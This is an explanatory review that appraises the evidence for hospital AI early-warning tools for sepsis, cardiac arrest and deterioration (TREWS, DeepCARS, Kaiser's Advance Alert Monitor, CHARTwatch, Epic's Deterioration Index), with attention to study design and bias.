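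Researchers who know which patients belong in which row can compare similar patients, and the apparent benefit disappears. Statistical adjustment is a more elaborate version of this comparison. Roy Adams told Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and vital signs and blood tests don't measure how obvious the infection looked at the bedside or how many other patients the doctor had that night. Freethink points out that a late answer may be a sign of an overwhelmed team, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

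The bias could also make a real benefit look smaller. Taj and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond faster to people who are more obviously unwell, and those people are more likely to die. So the true effect of a prompt answer could be smaller or larger than 18.7%.

Even a perfect estimate of that effect would not measure what a hospital gains by installing TREWS. A doctor who already suspects sepsis can confirm the alert in seconds and then do what she was going to do anyway. Her patient counts among those whose alerts were answered promptly, even though the alert did not change the patient's care. To measure the gain from TREWS, researchers need a comparison group of patients whose doctors did not have it.

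An article from October 2026, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, overlooks this distinction when it calls the work a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". It also contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model to argue that TREWS benefited from clinicians' involvement in its design. That may be true, but the evidence for the two tools isn't comparable. The Michigan researchers tested how many septic patients Epic's model missed, whereas Adams and colleagues studied deaths among patients TREWS had already caught.

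### The Korean study

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for a different alert, VUNO Med-DeepCARS version 1.3.2. The Korean company VUNO makes the product and employs several of the paper's authors. The product uses a neural network to turn heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. It does not use oxygen as an input, so the pneumonia patient's growing need for oxygen would raise her score only if those measurements changed too.

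The study covered 35,627 admissions to the general wards of Inha University Hospital in 2023. In 2,906 of them (8%), the patient's score reached the alert threshold of 95 at least once. These admissions included 46 of the 70 cardiac arrests, so the software was good at identifying high-risk patients.

Staff were free to ignore the alerts. Here is what happened to the patients whom they reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the first alert, and to the rest:

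| | Answered within 24 hours | Not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Deaths in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

After adjustment, the risk of arrest was 46% lower in the answered group (risk ratio 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88).

The hospital's rapid response team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and many patients in the unanswered group had come in outside those hours. Unanswered alerts may therefore partly reflect nights and weekends, when patients get less attention of every kind. Park and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week on which a patient was admitted, but not for the hour of the alert. They also intended to collect data on patients' other illnesses but could not. The unanswered group was two years older on average and had slightly worse early warning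 scores on admission. But the answered group had worse scores at the time of the alert, so it was not clearly the healthier group.

The 24-hour window creates another problem. Suppose the pneumonia patient's alert appears at 3 a.m. and her heart stops at 4, before anyone has responded. Her alert presumably counts as unanswered. A patient whom the team reviews after 20 hours must already have gone 20 hours without an arrest. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It is clear in the study's survival curves, which measure time from the response for answered patients and from the alert for the others. With only 46 arrests in all, a handful of early ones could account for much of the difference.

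Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. Staff who responded that late may have been reacting to the crisis itself, so the difference is weaker evidence for responding quickly than it looks.

The researchers calculated an E-value, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the response and the arrests to explain the whole effect. It was 3.1, which they considered reassuring. But the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect was only 1.5. A factor that made an unanswered alert and an arrest each about 1.5 times as likely could leave the result compatible with no benefit, and night staffing might well have effects that large.

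### VITAL-MD: letting chance decide who gets the alerts

Several of the same researchers have since run a much better test. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a trial of the same version of DeepCARS at four Korean teaching hospitals. Every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the alerts at a different time, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Each of the five phases lasts 2.4 months, with a week's gap around each switch.

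| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital to switch | Usual care | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| Second | Usual care | Usual care | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| Third | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Alerts | Alerts |
| Fourth | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Alerts |

The researchers can compare each hospital with itself before the switch and with hospitals that, in the same months, have not yet switched. A bad influenza season in phase 3 would raise the number of arrests in hospitals both with and without the alerts.

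During usual care the software still calculates scores but hides them from staff, so the researchers can compare patients who would have set off an alert with patients who did. The comparison includes everyone whose score crosses the threshold, whether or not staff responded, a rule known as intention to treat. A doctor's response to an alert therefore doesn't affect which group the patient is in, whereas it did in the TREWS and Inha studies.

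VITAL-MD finished recruiting on 31 March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027. The results may be inconclusive if fewer patients have arrests than the researchers assumed. They planned for about 7,000 patients over the threshold, half with alerts and half without, and assumed that 6.7% would have an arrest under usual care and 4.0% with the alerts, or about 235 arrests against 140. At Inha in 2023, only 2.1% of the patients with unanswered alerts had an arrest. If the rate under usual care is 2%, the same proportional reduction would mean 70 arrests against 42, a difference much harder to distinguish from chance, especially with only four hospitals. Each hospital chose its own threshold, so the rate could be higher this time.

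Inha is also one of the four hospitals, although the protocol requires sites that had never used DeepCARS. If its staff learned in 2023 to watch for the patients the software flags, usual care there may already have improved, and the trial would understate the software's benefit.

The number of deaths will matter as much as the number of arrests. The trial counts an arrest only if it requires resuscitation, and its protocol lists recommending a do-not-resuscitate order as one response to an alert. More of these orders would lower the number of arrests counted without saving anyone, though they may still be right for the patients.

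### Sepsis studies that counted every patient

Some studies of sepsis alerts have avoided sorting patients by whether anyone answered the alert. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, the alert that nurses had to acknowledge, in 6,217 patients with sepsis at two American emergency departments. They used 705 days of records from before the launch to predict how patients would have fared afterwards without the alert, allowing for the season and other influences. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain this method in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points.

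The COMPOSER study makes a better comparison than the TREWS study because it includes patients treated without the tool. But it has the usual weakness of a before-and-after study, since the researchers did not follow any hospital without COMPOSER over the same months.

The size of the fall in deaths is a reason for caution. Out of every 100 patients with sepsis, about five more received the full set of treatments and about two fewer died. If the extra treatment explained the whole fall, it would have saved two in every five of the additional patients who got it, although the study's figures imply that only about 11 in 100 patients would otherwise have died. COMPOSER may have helped in other ways, such as by getting antibiotics sooner to patients who would have had every treatment anyway. But probably either something other than COMPOSER contributed or the true effect is nearer the bottom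 of the range.

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in one American emergency department. For 285 patients, a quiet flag appeared in the record and an automatic message went to a pharmacist; another 313 received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the standard-care group. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Because patients were assigned at random, the staff's choices cannot explain these differences. The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevents deaths, and it can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. The software was a ready-made logistic regression, the same kind of model as Epic's first version, so a sophisticated model may not be necessary if the message reaches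 someone who can get the antibiotics given sooner.

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of electronic and manual alerts in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* and found a 19% lower risk of death when alerts were used. Only one of their 22 studies, Tarabichi's, was a randomised trial, so that estimate comes almost entirely from weaker comparisons.

The largest sepsis trial here found no benefit from its alert. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (Scott, Sevick and colleagues, 2025) tested the alert at four children's emergency departments in Colorado, using a stepped-wedge design like that of VITAL-MD. The software looked for children who were likely to develop septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, but were not yet in it. Among 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of those in the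 alert phases received antibiotics and fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected, compared with 38.9% in the control phases. The alert did not lead to earlier antibiotics or reduce how many children went into shock.

That outcome would have missed one way an alert can help. If it makes a doctor suspect sepsis an hour earlier, the time to treatment is also measured from an hour earlier, so the share of patients treated within an hour of suspicion may not change. The figures for shock do not have this problem, but they are imprecise. The odds of shock with the alert could have been anywhere from about half to two and a half times the odds without it.

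The investigators give a different explanation in CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025). They note that the four departments had spent ten years improving their sepsis care, which left less for software to add. They suggest that an alert might do more in hospitals without that history. Clinicians liked the tool as an unobtrusive safety net, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. The tool might prevent rare disasters that a trial of this size would not detect, but its popularity is not evidence that it does.

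### How reviewers graded the evidence

Taj and colleagues graded the risk of bias in each of the nine studies they reviewed, using separate scales for randomised and non-randomised studies. Three of the nine are about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Tool | Design | Risk of bias | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis flag with pharmacist message | Randomised | Low | |
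| Sepsis alert on a shared screen, Thailand | Randomised by shift | Some concerns | Unequal groups, and staff knew which shifts had the alert |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | Moderate | No comparison hospital over the same period |
| TREWS | Prompt against late answers | Serious | Clinicians' own behaviour defined the groups |
| Kaiser Permanente's deterioration programme | Staggered launch | Moderate | Hospitals may have launched in an order related to their quality |
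| ECG warning of high risk of death, Taiwan | Randomised | Low | |
| ECG alert for a weak heart, US primary care | Randomised by care team | Some concerns | Doctors who knew their group chose who had an ECG |
| ECG alert for a weak heart, Taiwan | Randomised | High | Researchers changed the main outcome |
| GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid (2024) | Randomised by doctor | Low | |

Taj and colleagues did not give every randomised trial a good grade. They rated TREWS the worst of their three non-randomised studies, for the right reason, and rated none of the three as low risk, a grade that is supposed to mean a study is about as trustworthy as a well-run randomised trial. Kim, Ko and colleagues were far more lenient. They used the scale for non-randomised studies and rated 16 of their 22 studies as low risk. The stricter grading is more convincing, because many other things can change when a hospital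 launches a sepsis programme.

None of the nine studies specified harms in advance as an outcome, so they provide little evidence about how many people received unnecessary antibiotics.

The review excluded children, so it left out the Colorado trial. It also omits the Inha study, CHARTwatch (a deterioration alert at a Toronto hospital) and CONCERN (a risk score based on nurses' record-keeping), although all three studies appeared before the search ended in May 2026. CONCERN is the most important omission because its trial reported fewer deaths, and Taj and colleagues found only one randomised trial that did, the Taiwanese test of ECG warnings.

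## Kaiser Permanente and St. Michael's Hospital: alerts with a planned response

In 2011, researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested whether telling a nurse about a high-risk patient is enough to help the patient. They paired eight medical wards by similar alert rates and randomly picked one ward from each pair (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013, *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*). On those four wards, software paged the charge nurse, who runs the shift, when a patient's risk of needing intensive care passed a threshold. The nurse had instructions to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or to call the rapid response team if the patient already looked very ill. On the other four wards, the software stored its alerts without sending them.

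The software was good at finding very sick patients. Of the 2,353 patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the other 17,678. But patients did no better when the nurse received the page.

| Patients with an alert | Nurse paged | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,194 | 1,159 |
| Moved to intensive care | 192 (16%) | 166 (14%) |
| Died in hospital | 127 (11%) | 117 (10%) |

The median alert came 25.5 hours before a move to intensive care and 8 hours before a death, so staff often had time to act. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the page failed because it relied on nurses to phone doctors and came with no specific treatment.

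In 2013 the same hospital tried a firmer response, sending the alerts to the rapid response team's nurse, who had no other clinical duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) had a computer randomly decide whether to send or hide the alert for each of 571 patients. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 7.3% died and 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 7.7% and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. The only gain was a shorter stay, 8.4 days on average instead of 9.4.

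This result suggests that a planned response may not be enough to make an alert effective, but the trial was small. Only 43 patients died, and the odds of death with the alerts could have been anywhere from half to 1.8 times the odds without them. Both groups also had the same rapid response team, which ward staff had become used to calling. Calls from these wards rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. The trial therefore measured what an alert adds where staff already know the team and call it often. A hospital might gain more by introducing an alert and reorganising its response at the same time, as Kaiser Permanente and St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto both did.

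### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente is an American health insurer and care provider with 21 hospitals in Northern California. In 2012, its researchers published a first model for predicting deterioration, according to Mann and colleagues. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the current program, the Advance Alert Monitor. It scores patients using a logistic regression fitted to 649,418 earlier hospital stays, based on laboratory results, vital signs, long-term illnesses and other items from the record.

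In a two-hospital pilot that began in 2013, clinicians could see the scores on a screen that updated every six hours. Kaiser then changed the design, and the software now calculates scores every hour without showing them to hospital staff. Escobar and colleagues say hiding the scores protects staff from alert fatigue. They cite a study from elsewhere in which automated NEWS alerts frustrated clinicians and were largely ignored by ward nurses.

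Suppose the pneumonia patient is in a Kaiser hospital and gets worse at 3 a.m. The software estimates that she has a 9% chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. The threshold is 8%, so an alert goes to a specially trained nurse at a remote centre. That nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital. Kaiser staffs the rapid response post day and night and assigns it no regular patients. The rapid response nurse does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor. The doctor decides what to do, which can include moving her to intensive care before she collapses, asking for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps following her record and checks that the hospital has completed each step.

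Palliative care specialists relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide which treatments they want. They are part of the response because some patients who set off an alert are near the end of life, and escalating their care quickly could put them in intensive care when they would have refused it. The software scores patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, who may still want other treatment, but not patients who have already chosen comfort care only.

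The program sends about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The 8% threshold keeps this workload light, but at that threshold the score misses about half of cases (its sensitivity is 49%).

### Fewer deaths at 19 hospitals

Kaiser introduced the program at its other 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. For hospitals that did not have it yet, the researchers used old records to work out which patients would have set off an alert. They compared 15,487 stays in which an alert went to the nurses with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the alert threshold before the hospital had the program. They counted every patient over the threshold, whether or not staff responded, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the TREWS study.

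Within 30 days of crossing the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for severity of illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues put the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points. About 80 of every 1,000 ward patients crossed the threshold, so this difference amounts to an estimated three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients. Patients with alerts also went to intensive care less often, and survivors went home sooner.

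Taj and colleagues worried in their review that the order in which hospitals launched the alerts might be related to the hospitals' quality. Kaiser's leaders did choose most of the order for practical reasons. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between hospitals, so a hospital that had always been better could not create the effect, but one that was already improving when it launched could.

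If Kaiser's hospitals had been improving generally, patients who never crossed the alert threshold should have benefited too. Their risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), which counts in the program's favour. But their admissions to intensive care fell by 6%, which alerts about other patients can't have caused directly.

It is also unclear what staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave, or how often patients changed their instructions about resuscitation. Patients in the program were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that does not explain why fewer of them died. Staff may have given the same treatments a few hours earlier, but the researchers could not check this because they did not know exactly when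 clinicians acted. The researchers accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have lowered the death rate instead.

Some of the results for single hospitals look too good. At one that joined in late November 2018, the death rate among patients who crossed the threshold fell from 23% to 9%, based on only 109 stays with the program. Part of the reason may be that the researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. The longest follow-up was 3.6 years, the length of the whole study, so they probably had less than 30 days of follow-up for anyone who crossed the threshold in the final month. Every hospital had the program by then, so any missed deaths would make the program look better. This probably affected only about 1,000 of the 15,487 stays, too few to explain most of the difference.

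### CHARTwatch on a Toronto ward

CHARTwatch covers the 78-bed general internal medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital. The project began when its developers asked patients, clinicians and hospital leaders what they would most like AI to predict, according to the University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. One of the top answers was which patients might die or need intensive care.

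In *From compute to care* (2022), Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues report that clinicians recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each correct one, and that the developers considered this when they set the tool's alert threshold. A committee of doctors and nurses from general medicine, intensive care and palliative care met weekly with the lead data scientist to refine the response to alerts. The team ran the software silently from November 2019 and found that its connections to the databases of drug orders and nurses' notes were unreliable. The developers removed both kinds of data from the model, which performed as well without them. The pandemic delayed the launch until August 2020, when two of the ward's seven medical teams began using the tool. All seven had it by 20 October.

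The software sorts patients into low, medium and high risk every hour. When a patient becomes high risk, it pages the charge nurse's phone and the medical team's phone, which a resident (a doctor in specialist training) usually carries. Charge nurses also receive a list of all patients' risk groups twice a day. They use it to assign experienced nurses to the patients at highest risk and to avoid giving one nurse several such patients. The palliative care team receives a daily list of patients newly rated high risk and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

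Yuna Lee, the division head, told the University of Toronto that senior staff assess a patient "right away" after an alert and that nurses then check on the patient every one to two hours. Pou-Prom and colleagues measured a less demanding standard, which calls for vital signs every four hours, the most often that the ward routinely takes them. They counted the standard as met if the patient had at least four sets of measurements, although one every four hours would make six in a day. Even so, staff met it for only 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022.

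The ward averaged 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients, or one for every 32 patients, close to Kaiser's rate. After an alert, the software sends no more about that patient for 48 hours. In March 2022 the team also began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth, because staff had complained that a few patients set off a very large number. About 27% of the patients with alerts later died or moved to intensive care, palliative care or a unit for sicker patients. That is nearly three false alerts for each correct one, more than the clinicians had recommended, though some of the "false" alerts may have been for patients whom early treatment saved.

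### The 26% fall, and the wards without the tool

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared 4,023 admissions after the launch with 9,626 from the years before it. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care, which the university called unexpected deaths, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. After adjustment, the risk was 26% lower (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00).

This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, including the pandemic. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but this ward was the hospital's main one for COVID-19, and the hospital had moved patients and created new teams to cope.

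The later patients may also have been less ill to begin with. According to the university's figures, 17% of patients reached high risk before the launch and 12% afterwards. An alert goes out only once a patient has reached high risk, so it can't have prevented that first rating. Unless the software counted patients differently on old records than it did live, the ward was probably treating healthier people after the launch. Verma and colleagues weighted the two groups so that their measured characteristics matched, which should correct for some of this difference.

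A difference-in-differences analysis goes further by subtracting the change in a group that never had the tool. Verma and colleagues used the hospital's heart, lung and kidney units. These are their death rates, expressed per 1,000 admissions:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, which got CHARTwatch | 21 | 16 | −5 |
| Heart, lung and kidney units, which did not | 21 | 19 | −2 |
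| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−3** |

Deaths fell by 2 per 1,000 in the other units, which didn't use CHARTwatch. If general medicine's rate would also have fallen by 2 without the tool, from 21 to 19, only the further drop to 16 could be due to CHARTwatch. That would be three deaths avoided per 1,000 instead of five, or a relative fall of 16% instead of 24%.

After adjustment, the researchers estimated a relative risk of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.24), so CHARTwatch may have halved these deaths, had no effect, or increased them by about a quarter. Verma and colleagues report that deaths fell significantly in general medicine but not in the other units. This difference is weak evidence for the tool, because the estimate for the other units (0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.28) is too imprecise to rule out the same 26% fall as in general medicine.

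The method also depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is doubtful here because the pandemic disrupted general medicine more than most units.

CHARTwatch sends a list of high-risk patients to the palliative care team. If more dying patients then receive palliative care, their deaths no longer count as non-palliative, and the non-palliative death rate falls even though nobody has lived longer. That rate therefore needs to be read alongside the rate for all deaths. Kaiser's 30-day mortality included every death, so it did not have this problem.

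The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises research in emergency medicine, called the half-percentage-point difference in death rates tiny. It calculated that the result would not have been statistically significant if seven patients had had different outcomes. The second criticism is stronger, because avoiding five deaths per 1,000 admissions would be a larger benefit than Kaiser's three, but the study can't establish that the tool caused the difference. Four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTwatch and may acquire shares in Signal1, the start-up that bought it.

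### How much of the benefit came from the staff

Both programs changed much more than the software. Kaiser had remote nurses, rapid response nurses on duty at all hours, staff training, and someone to check that each step had happened. St. Michael's trained every new nurse on the ward, about 100 residents a year, and about 20 senior doctors, and it used the risk groups to assign patients to nurses.

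Some of these measures could have helped without a learned model. A rapid response nurse who is free at 3 a.m. can help any patient on the ward, and a charge nurse could use NEWS2 to decide where to assign the most experienced nurses. To find out what the model contributes, researchers would have to give some hospitals the same staff, training and response but a simpler score. Neither study did this, and Escobar and colleagues leave separating the effects to future research. The closest evidence is from the 2013 trial in St. Louis, where both groups had the same team and the alert made no visible difference to deaths. That trial was too small to settle the question, but it gives some reason to suspect that the reorganised response produced much of the benefit at Kaiser.

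Kosmidis and colleagues treat the model and the work that goes with it as one intervention, which makes sense for a hospital that can copy the whole program, but many cannot. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not be feasible elsewhere. A hospital that buys a score and only pages its charge nurses has more reason to expect results like those of the 2011 trial than like Kaiser's.

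All 21 of Kaiser's Northern California hospitals eventually adopted the program. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* examines how CHARTwatch performs for patients of different ages and sexes, for homeless patients, and for people from different kinds of neighbourhood. The comparison group was again patients from before the launch. Stronger evidence on either program has been slow to appear. Reviews by Taj and colleagues in August 2026 and Kosmidis and colleagues in October 2026 still rely on the 2020 Kaiser study and the 2024 Toronto study for the programs' effects on patients.

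## The Epic Deterioration Index: one score, two ways of using it

Kaiser built its own model and paid remote nurses to follow up its alerts, but hospitals that use Epic's record system can get a deterioration score from Epic. According to Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Epic released its Deterioration Index in 2017, a year before the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, but the best score at which to act is unclear. Hospitals differ on who should receive the alert. Stanford Hospital in California sent it to the patient's own nurse and doctor, while RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent it to the rapid response team.

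### How the index works

Every 15 minutes the software takes 31 items from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and turns them into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die.

The model is an ordinal logistic regression. The ordinary logistic regression in the first Epic Sepsis Model gave the risk of a single event. The ordinal version ranks several outcomes by severity and uses one weighted sum, S, to estimate the chance of each level or worse. Each level has its own cut-off, c, and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c − S)). Here is an example with invented levels and numbers:

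| | Team call or worse | Intensive care or worse | Arrest or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, c | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chance when S = 1 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Chance when S = 2 | 50% | 27% | 5% |

If the patient's breathing gets faster and S rises from 1 to 2, all three chances rise. Nobody outside Epic can do this calculation for the real index. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021), a comparison of models at the University of Michigan, Epic had not made the index's structure, parameters or training procedure public.

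The index also shares a weakness of the first sepsis model, because rapid response calls partly reflect when staff used to worry.

### Tests against simple scores and eCART

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It used data from 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses of Yale New Haven Health, in the north-eastern United States. eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC (0.895), followed by NEWS2 (0.831); NEWS (0.829); the Rothman Index, another commercial product (0.828); Epic's index (0.808); and MEWS, an older bedside score (0.757). NEWS beat Epic's index at all seven campuses.

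These figures are higher than those in Churpek's 21-hospital study, partly because Edelson and colleagues drew one random score from each stay instead of using every score. The last column of this table is calculated from their patient counts.

| Score and threshold | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients caught | Median warning | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 32% | 84% | 31 hours | 12% |
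| Epic's index, 41 | 33% | 82% | 31 hours | 11% |
| eCARTv5, 94 | 20% | 84% | 22 hours | 19% |
| NEWS, 7 | 14% | 67% | 8 hours | 22% |
| Epic's index, 54 | 10% | 54% | 1 hour | 24% |
| eCARTv5, 97 | 13% | 76% | 11 hours | 27% |

At the lower thresholds, Epic's index and NEWS did almost equally well, and eCARTv5 caught as many patients with far fewer false alarms. At the higher thresholds, Epic's index flagged fewer patients than NEWS and missed more who deteriorated. The figure of a single hour of warning understates how early the index flagged the patients it caught, because Edelson and colleagues counted every missed patient as zero hours, and the index missed 46% of those who deteriorated. More than nine in ten of the patients it caught had at least an hour of warning.

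AgileMD, which makes eCART, is among the authors' affiliations, so they had an interest in how its competitors performed. Edelson and colleagues also calculated eCART and NEWS from old records, whereas Epic's index had run live and staff could see it. If staff rescued a patient because of a high Epic score, that score would count as a false alarm. But the ranking was similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which makes this a less likely explanation for the ranking.

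Earlier studies disagree about whether Epic's index is better than NEWS. It appeared to do better at Michigan and at Vanderbilt University, but the Vanderbilt researchers counted rapid response calls as deterioration, which could have favoured the index if staff made those calls after seeing its score. The index seems to be roughly as accurate as NEWS, with the advantage that nobody has to add it up. There is stronger evidence that eCART is more accurate than NEWS. When Churpek and colleagues ran eCART live on 205,946 admissions, its AUROC was 0.828, against 0.767 for NEWS. However, they did not test Epic's index, and AgileMD was involved in that study too.

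### A November 2026 claim about low-risk patients

A more complex model may still add little for most patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of about 2.1 million encounters at 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The researchers compared how well NEWS and a gradient-boosted model that also used laboratory results and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. They did not test Epic's index. They judged both by net benefit, which credits correct identifications and subtracts a penalty for false alarms.

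| Patients | Largest gain over NEWS, per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 |
| NEWS 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 |

For a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, a gain of 1.9 per 10,000 means about four more correct identifications a year. But few patients with a low NEWS die within a day, so even a perfect model could not gain much in this group. The outcome also leaves out patients who went to intensive care and survived, who are among those an early warning is supposed to help.

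The gain among high-risk patients is also limited, because a NEWS of 7 already calls for an emergency assessment. A better model would mostly help staff decide which of these patients to see first. The researchers used old records, so they measured only prediction. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for unstable patients. A high alert threshold already largely restricts alerts to such patients, and at Stanford about 8% of patients reached it.

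### Stanford: the patient's own nurse and doctor

Doctors and nurses on Stanford's general medical wards spend much of the day apart. According to the study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), each team of doctors looks after an average of 12 patients spread over many units and reads patient records on mobile devices. Nurses mostly stay in one unit and use a computer on wheels. So a nurse and a doctor can each know something worrying about a patient without having discussed it.

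Suppose the pneumonia patient's score reaches 65 at Stanford. The software alerts her nurse and her doctor at the same time and prompts them to hold a structured huddle, a short conversation with a checklist of possible reasons for her decline. They should consider preventive measures and plan what to do if she gets worse, but no particular action is required.

Stanford chose an alert threshold of 65 after testing how well the index predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its patients. At that threshold, about 20% of alerts were correct and the index caught about 20% of events. The hospital accepted many missed cases to keep the number of alerts manageable.

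Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients on four units that adopted the alert during 2021. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Comparing all patients who had an alert with all who did not would not isolate the alert's effect, because the first group was sicker. The design relies on the threshold being arbitrary. A patient whose highest score is 65.2 is hardly sicker than one whose highest score is 64.8, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them, but only the first patient's nurse and doctor receive an alert.

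Few patients land that close to the line, so the researchers also use those a little further away. These invented figures show how:

| Highest score | 59 | 61 | 63 | 67 | 69 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients with an escalation | 26% | 29% | 32% | 28% | 31% | 34% |

The alert lowers risk by an estimated 10 percentage points at the threshold score of 65. A line through the first three figures reaches 35% there, and a line through the last three starts at 25%. Average risk is still slightly higher with an alert (31%) than without one (29%), because patients with alerts have higher scores and risk rises by 1.5 percentage points with each point of the score.

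In the real data, Gallo and colleagues fitted their lines to 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, giving more weight to those closest to it. They defined an escalation as a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
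| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

The main result is an absolute reduction of about 10 patients with an escalation per 100 patients at the threshold. A 10% relative reduction would be much smaller, about 3.5 fewer patients per 100 if, say, 35 in 100 had otherwise needed an escalation. None of the components was statistically significant alone, and the study was far too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

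Patients on either side of the line were similar in age and other illnesses, which supports comparing them. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores staff had never seen, they found no drop at 65 (2.7 points higher, 95% confidence interval −3.7 to 9.1). So something about the alert probably changed what happened to patients.

The size of the change is much less certain. The estimate favoured the alert at every range of scores the researchers used, but the confidence interval included zero when the range extended more than nine points on either side. The protocol also described a stepped-wedge study on six units, a different design from the one Gallo and colleagues reported. The result applies to patients with scores near 65, and a patient who scores 85 may be so plainly ill that an alert adds nothing.

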